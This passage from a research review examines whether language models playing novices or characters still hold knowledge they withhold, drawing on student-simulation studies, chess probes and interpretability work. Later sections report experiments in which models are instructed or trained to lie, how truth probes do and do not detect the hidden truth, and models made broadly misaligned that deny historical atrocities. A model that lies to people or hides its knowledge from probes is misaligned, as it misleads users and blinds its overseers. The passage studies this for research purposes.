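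Do and colleagues' test is hard to pass, though, because the prompt gave the model the pupil's wrong answer without saying which misconception caused it. A real pupil might also recheck the work after hearing that it was wrong, and the study had no real pupils for comparison. Xu and colleagues' profiles did spell out the misconceptions, which may explain the conflicting results. A stronger model is better at following a detailed profile, but it is also better at solving the problem when the prompt leaves it free to.

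### Speech that a character can't hear or understand

In other experiments, the prompt itself contains the information that the character shouldn't know. In one scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror. A character who knows no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The model can read Spanish, but the character should not be able to answer.

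A correct answer could be a lucky guess, so Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a twin with a different hidden fact. Leakage is measured by net use, which is the share of replies that mention the scene's own fact minus the share that mention its twin's. If 70% of replies name the right object or place and 3% name the twin's, net use is 67 percentage points.

Across 11 open models, net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked the models outside the role whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes they got right, net use was still 68.4 points. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot where the envelope was.

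The unheard-speech scenes test only whether the model withholds a fact it has just read. The foreign-language scenes are closer to a test of skill, because the character lacks an ability that the model has. Models used that ability anyway. Leakage also grew with size among the small Qwen3.5 models, from 13.9 points with 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 with 9 billion. This is the expected pattern if a model needs the skill before it can leak.

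But most of the proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and two Gemini models never leaked at more than 9 points in the main tests, and they still passed on what the character could understand in about 99% of control replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked at 26 points in the foreign-language scenes, but at 3 points with more reasoning. Reasoning made little difference in those scenes for most of the open models Zhang tested with it.

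Even models that kept to the character's knowledge often did so only in one prompt format. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points on speech the character had not heard when Zhang changed only the layout of the data describing the scene. Four format changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points. A model that had really taken on the character's ignorance should not regain the missing knowledge when the layout changes. The surface-cue account can explain why the layout affects whether the model reveals the knowledge, but not how the model acquired it.

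Zhang stopped the leaks by giving the model only what the character could perceive. Net use in a second set of scenes fell from 60.7 points to zero.

### Predicting a learner instead of playing one

Removing information from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training, such as how to subtract. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead asked the model to predict a particular learner's answer. Their system summarises the learner's past work in the third person, then predicts how the learner will handle the current question, including any mistake. Fixed rules turn this prediction into limits on the answer, such as "one concrete error at this step", and the model writes an answer within them.

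In one question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The trip takes 30 minutes there and 20 back, so the average speed is 600/50 = 12 metres per minute. HACHIMI-II predicted that one pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real pupil got the question wrong, while three role-play methods using the same underlying model all gave the correct answer of 12.

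The difference was largest on the science section of a Brazilian school exam. The weakest third of students got 22% of the questions right. When simulating these students, role-play methods got 78% to 83% right, and HACHIMI-II got 15%. In real tutoring conversations, the role-play methods made no mistake in 82% to 93% of the turns where the real learner had made one.

Role-played pupils sometimes scored too low. On a set of third-grade maths questions, they got only about 50% right, while real pupils got 83%. Jiang and colleagues count this as leakage too, because the model, rather than the learner it was playing, determined the level of performance. But a score that is too low doesn't show knowledge the pupil shouldn't have. The more general problem is that role-played strong and weak pupils got almost the same score.

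Jiang and colleagues argue that prediction works better than role-play because it uses the model's knowledge instead of asking the model to suppress it. Their results suggest a narrower explanation, that the system needs an explicit decision about what the learner will get wrong. The model then only has to carry out that decision, much as it would follow a request to fail. Describing the learner in the third person was not enough. When they kept that description but removed the step that predicts how the learner will handle each question, simulated accuracy on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% to 80%, while real students averaged 39%.

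Explicit instructions can also produce gaps in particular skills. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) gave models a list of the maths skills a pupil had and lacked, told them to make consistent mistakes on the missing ones, and included examples. Claude kept most of its accuracy on the skills the pupil had, but scored 0% on fourth-grade fractions when they were listed as missing.

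That score is too low to be explained by ignorance, because a pupil guessing on roughly 25 four-option questions about fractions would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting every one wrong. Claude must have recognised the right answers and avoided them, so it was using its own knowledge of fractions to simulate a pupil who lacked it.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to make the model itself a novice. Machine unlearning is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. They applied it to Mistral-7B using multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python. They trained the model towards plausible wrong answers on 10% to 50% of the questions in the most common topics.

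The original model got about 85% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to about 75% with the least unlearning and below 50% with the two highest amounts. Training the model on the forgotten answers restored some of the lost accuracy, as did training it on explanations from another model acting as a coach.

This doesn't show that the model ever lost the knowledge. A preference for certain answer letters may have hidden some of it, as in Gan and colleagues' weakened model. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the model kept the capability if retraining it was much quicker than teaching it from scratch, but Song and colleagues didn't compare it with a model that had never had the knowledge. They also say that unlearning produced more novice-like answers than prompting did, but they compared the unlearned model only with the original and left the comparison with prompting to future work.

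The role a model plays during training affects its skill. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three small models trained on pupils' misconceptions. Training them as novices who held a misconception made them worse at solving problems correctly, unless the training also included correct examples. Training them as tutors who predicted the misconception improved their overall accuracy. Only the tutor has a reason to keep the correct method separate from the pupil's mistake.

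### Is it knowledge or helpfulness?

Every leak shows that the model still had access to the relevant knowledge while playing someone who lacked it. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the simulated-writer account. It fits the shared-skill account better, although a character who is only pretending not to know could leak knowledge in the same way.

The frequency of leaks is harder to interpret. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the problem the competence paradox. They argue that models cannot "unknow" what they have learned, and that developers train them to be capable, to correct themselves and to help. That training could make correct answers more likely even if the model could otherwise imitate a novice convincingly. Frequent leaks might then result from post-training rather than from a limit on what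 personas can do.

Some evidence supports this. In Zhang's scenes, net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what someone had said, but 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. Do and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of pupils who changed their answer only after relevant feedback, and its selective flip score rose by 0.555 on arithmetic. They taught the model a way of responding and did not try to remove any of its mathematical knowledge. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* that training made simulated students more realistic than prompting did, though still not very realistic.

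Opinion surveys also provide indirect evidence. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the base model's spread of answers was closer to that of real people. Because opinion questions have no right answers for a model to reveal, this shows only that post-training can make a model worse at imitating people.

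Other results fit the helpfulness explanation less well. The proprietary models in Zhang's study were also post-trained to be helpful, yet most of them rarely leaked. When Zhang asked open models to write a character's line as the author of the scene, without playing a role, net use fell by only about 6 points. Zhang suggests the models are continuing a familiar kind of story, since fiction often tells readers what the characters have missed.

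A more direct test would have a base model and its post-trained version continue the same transcript of a real novice working on problems, mistakes included. If only the post-trained version started solving problems correctly, post-training would be the likely cause of the leaks. If both did, the difficulty would be in simulating ignorance itself.

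## Evidence from inside the model

When a model playing a beginner gives a wrong answer, it may not have worked out the right one, or it may have worked it out and not used it. The text can look the same either way, so researchers have examined the model's internal activations. The most detailed work of this kind is on chess.

### Why researchers use chess

Chess players have ratings, which give "beginner" and "expert" a numerical meaning. In the Elo system, a player rated $R_A$ who meets a player rated $R_B$ has an expected score of

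$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

Researchers can also grade every move with chess programs, which are now far stronger than any human. A short program can determine from the board whether a knight is under attack, so researchers can reliably check a probe's output. It would be much harder to list the facts a model needs for a chemistry question, or to say how many of them a "beginner student" should know.

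### A skill direction in a model of game text

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million online chess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character, and nobody gave them the rules. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes on its activations identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on the same network with random weights.

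Predicting the next move well also requires a model to account for the players' skill. Karvonen trained another probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The training text contained no ratings, but the probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The board probes worked best at layer 12 and the skill probe at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the position and some possible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it picks.

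To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The result is a vector $p$ that points from weak play towards strong play. During new games, he added a multiple of it to the activations $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model play better and a negative one worse. In each condition the model played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games started normally, and others started after 20 random moves. These are the win rates, with a draw counted as half a win:

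| Model and start | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random moves first | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random moves first | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector helped much more after random moves, probably because random moves resemble those of very weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The model had apparently been following bad moves with more bad moves, and the vector corrected its estimate of the players' skill.

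In a normal game, the model was probably already playing about as well as it could, because the average rating in the training games was 1,690, which is above the model's own level. Adding the vector could therefore improve its play only a little, while subtracting the vector could harm it much more. The simulated-writer account similarly predicts that novice personas will lower performance more than expert personas raise it.

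The gain from 69.6% to 72.3% is about three standard errors, but Karvonen tried several settings and reported the best, so some of it may be luck. The gain after random moves is far too large to explain that way, though the resulting 43.2% is still well short of 69.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the strange positions that random moves produce, which the model would play worse whatever its estimate of the players' skill.

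*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit in Allie, a network that receives both players' ratings at the start of each game. When Allie was set to match its opponent's rating, it performed at 1134 against players rated 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated 2500. Against the 2500-rated players, it rose to 2260 when it always chose its most probable move at a stated rating of 2500. It reached 2528 only when it searched through possible continuations before moving. A high rating in the input can make a network imitate a grandmaster, but the network still needs search to do the calculation that a grandmaster does.

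Karvonen's experiment shows that a model's estimate of skill affects how well it plays chess, but not what happens to the model's knowledge when the estimate is low. The model might no longer detect a threat to its queen, or it might detect the threat and choose a move that ignores it.

### Maia-2 at different ratings

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tried to separate these possibilities using Maia-2, a chess network trained to predict the move a human of a given rating would make, including mistakes. The researchers could switch between its 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, without changing the position or the network's weights.

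They first collected positions where Maia-2 chose a worse move at low ratings, switched to the best move at some higher rating, and never switched back. Of 2.28 million such positions, they kept the 1.15 million where the lowest level's move was a blunder, meaning that it reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Chess programs value a position in hundredths of a pawn. If that value is $v$, the chance of winning is roughly

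$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,v}}$$

In an even position, a move that loses slightly more than a pawn is therefore a blunder.

Next, the researchers defined 172 chess concepts, each either present in a position or absent. Of these, 128 concern whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others cover danger to the king, forks (one piece attacking two more valuable ones) and pins (a piece that can't move without exposing its king). In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rated choice failed to handle at least one concept that the high-rated choice handled correctly.

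The researchers then trained linear probes to detect each concept from Maia-2's activations, separately for every rating level and for each of the network's two transformer blocks. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the levels. Probes trained at one level also worked at others. Those trained at the highest level were about 93% accurate at the lowest.

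Maia-2 therefore still encoded the threats that its moves at low rating levels failed to address. To test whether that information could support better moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into a score for each move. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, using the best move as the right answer at every rating level.

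They also tried improving the moves without retraining any part of Maia-2. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept and, as a control, features picked at random. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in new positions:

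| Rating given to Maia-2 | No change | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The new output layers nearly removed the difference between the ratings, and the remaining mistakes were less serious. At levels where Maia-2 had originally chosen wrongly, 52.5% of its moves were blunders before retraining and 8.0% were afterward. Amplifying the relevant features reduced the original blunder rate to 32.1% and changed the probes' average accuracy by less than one point.

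To test whether the new layers had succeeded only because they had been trained on activations from the low levels, Jiao and colleagues trained another set on activations from the highest level alone. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so a way of using the activations learned at expert level also works at beginner level.

### How play can change while knowledge stays the same

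A simple model shows how one network could hold the same knowledge at every rating and use it differently. Suppose it is choosing between the best move and a tempting bad one. Let $k$ be the strength of its internal evidence for the best move, $w_r$ the weight that this evidence gets at rating $r$, and $t$ the pull of the bad move. Then

$$P(\text{best move}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_r k - t)}}$$

In an invented example, $k$ is 4 and $t$ is 2 at every rating, while the weight is 1 for an expert and 0.25 for a beginner. The expert finds the best move 88% of the time and the beginner 27%, but a probe that measures $k$ gives the same reading for both.

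In these terms, retraining the output layer raises the weight, while amplifying the relevant features raises $k$. Tripling $k$ to 12 would make the beginner find the best move 73% of the time, even with the same weight. Karvonen's vector instead changes the estimated rating $r$.

The beginner's moves alone would not reveal this arrangement, because beginners would also find the best move 27% of the time if the weight were 1 at every rating but $k$ fell to 1 for them. Probes trained separately at each level might not distinguish the two cases either, because a weak signal can still be easy to detect. Transfer between levels is better evidence, because a probe trained on a strong signal would probably miss a much weaker one, and the probes trained at the highest level lost only about 3 points when tested at the lowest.

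The shared-skill and simulated-writer accounts could both be partly right about such a network, because it has the same knowledge at every rating but adjusts its level of play to the player it is simulating. It would also be prone to competence leakage. If the knowledge is still present when the network plays as a beginner, a change in the question could be enough to make the network use it.

### Limits of the chess evidence

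Jiao and colleagues used only positions where Maia-2 found the best move at the highest rating and blundered at the lowest. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the overall difference between weak and strong play comes from unused knowledge. Accuracy in the band below 1200 started at 14.4% instead of zero because that band combines the lowest level with the next one up.

Maia-2's design also makes some of the stability in the probe results unsurprising. The part of the network that first processes the board doesn't receive the rating. Its output then passes through both transformer blocks, where the rating can affect how the network combines board features but doesn't erase them. A language model, by contrast, receives the persona and the question as one text, so they can interact from the first layer on.

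The new output layers are the most impressive result, but they were trained on the right moves, so they may have added skill as well as revealing it. As Jiao and colleagues point out, an output layer can only reweight information already in the activations. But the activations describe nearly everything on the board, and in principle the best move follows from the board alone, so it is unclear how much of the work of finding that move the network had already done. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts what light training can quickly bring out, Maia-2 had the capability at every rating.

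Each new layer was also trained and tested only on positions that involved the same concept and where the best move dealt with that concept. A layer trained on positions where the piece on f3 needs saving could improve just by favouring moves that save it. This is an advantage over a real beginner, who often struggles to notice which of several features of a position matters. When the researchers applied each layer to positions about other concepts, it mostly did worse than the original layer. They take this as evidence that each layer had learned to use one kind of knowledge, but a layer that had only learned to favour certain moves would produce the same pattern. Maia-2 had a similar advantage when the researchers amplified its features, because they chose the features to suit the position.

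The 172 concepts all describe the current board. None measures the ability to plan several moves ahead, which is also part of a player's strength, so a low rating could weaken planning without affecting any of the probes. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that language models work the same way or that Maia-2 is deliberately hiding anything.

### Do language models know more than they answer?

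Researchers have mostly asked the related question of whether probes can find right answers that a language model doesn't give under an ordinary prompt. For example, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the other half each contained one edit that made them invalid. The model always answered "yes", so it was right half the time.

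A linear probe on the model's activations did far better, even on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, it scored the valid one higher 96.4% of the time (an AUC of 0.964, where guessing gives 0.5).

But most of this knowledge was not hidden deep inside the network. Just before answering, the model computes a score for each possible word, and it says "yes" if the margin

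$$m = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

is above zero. The margin alone had an AUC of 0.887. It was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero for all of them. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as "yes" only if the margin passed a higher threshold, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Gan and colleagues' weakened model had a similar problem, in that a bias towards the letter D hid much of what it knew.

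The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model and only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. Some of what the probe detected was unrelated to logic, since a probe trained on activations from prompts without the premises still had an AUC of 0.817, presumably because some of the edited conclusions sounded implausible. On a task that involved following four to six moves on a grid, where plausibility gave no clue, the probe's AUC was 0.581, probably because the model had not worked out the answer.

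The choice of comparison also matters in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). The study used 50 questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how far their activations lay in that direction. On school science questions, this method beat the model's own probabilities by up to 32 points. However, those probabilities measured how likely the model was to write each answer when it saw the question without the other options.

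Part of the advantage may come from a weak baseline, because a model that saw all the options and picked one might have done better. On TruthfulQA, the gain was between 38 and 52 points. The benchmark's wrong answers are things people often say, so a model trained on human text may assign them high probability even when it has evidence against them.

The direction did not help select correct answers from those a model had written itself. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five written answers to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the format of the written answers, which varied much more than that of the short answers used to find the direction.

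Other studies found smaller gains from activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations improved the AUC for detecting wrong answers by 0.002 to 0.060 over information from the output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations were at most about 3 points better than features of the prompt at predicting whether an answer was right. The paper's explanation is that a model's activations must contain some trace of its own decision whether to refuse a question, but the model may have no internal record of whether an answer is true, since that depends on the world.

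*Revealing economic facts* (2025) is a counterexample. A linear model trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. Writing an exact figure may express partial knowledge less effectively than choosing one of four lettered answers.

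None of these experiments gave the model a novice persona, but they provide a baseline for comparison. If probes found only slightly more information than the model's output contained under an ordinary prompt, but far more than it contained on the same task under a novice persona, that would suggest the persona had stopped the model from using information it had.

### Probes on models that answer falsely

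Such a gap is hard to measure because a probe may not measure what its name suggests. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared two models' activations when they judged factual statements under truthful, neutral or deceptive instructions. The deceptive instructions changed activations related to truth. This could mean that a model told to lie no longer represents the truth in the same way, and that a model playing a beginner might not either.

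*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such a conclusion can be wrong. In the experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn to detect either the true value or the expected answer, because the two always match. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that had learned the expected answer would identify the wrong value.

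One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, meaning it nearly always ranked true and false the wrong way round. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true value.

A probe trained on a model's normal, mostly correct answers would have the same weakness. If the probe's accuracy fell when the model played a beginner, the probe might have been detecting the answer the model was about to give instead of the correct one. The Maia-2 probes largely avoid this problem because they detect facts about the board rather than the chosen move.

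Jayabahu's result is also limited because the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may only have found a stored copy of it. Keeping a number available while reporting a different one is much easier than solving a problem while playing a character who can't solve it.

Even a probe that measures the truth may detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B when it was instructed to judge statements deceptively. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they matched a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

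Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed about 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Some of what the probe detected therefore influenced the answers, but the features that best matched the probe were often not the most influential. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest, since nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers only one layer of one model, but it shows why high probe accuracy does not prove that a model uses the information. Jiao and colleagues have stronger evidence of such use, because amplifying the relevant features improved Maia-2's moves.

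### Facts that a character would deny

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied personas directly, but measured beliefs instead of skill. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and used truth probes to see how the model represented claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

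A system prompt was enough to make the model identify itself as the character every time, but it had little effect on the truth probes. For all 15 characters, the probes scored false claims that the character would have believed as slightly less false than false claims the character would have rejected, but the difference was far too small to make the believed claims look true.

Sturgeon and colleagues then trained the model on 300 answers written in character. On the probes' scale, where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1, this raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. These beliefs scored well above ordinary falsehoods even before the training, which suggests that the probes partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

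A behavioural test that doesn't rely on probes also supports the main result. The researchers made the trained model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then told it that many experts disagreed. It stood by the claim only 14% of the time, often backing down while staying in character, compared with 65% for claims that were true both in the character's time and today.

More intensive training had a deeper effect. Open Character Training, a method that teaches a model a character's values and has it write about itself as that character, raised probe scores for the false beliefs by 0.124. The model then defended those beliefs 62% of the time and denied modern facts much more often than before. Models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice shifted even further, with probe scores for some harmful falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, rising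 by 0.28.

A prompted persona thus seems to leave most of a language model's factual knowledge in place and change which parts appear in its answers, much as a low rating does in the chess model Maia-2. Training can also change how the model represents the facts. The parallel with chess is incomplete, because a model can deny that the Earth orbits the Sun just by changing what it states, but must solve problems differently to imitate a weak student convincingly.
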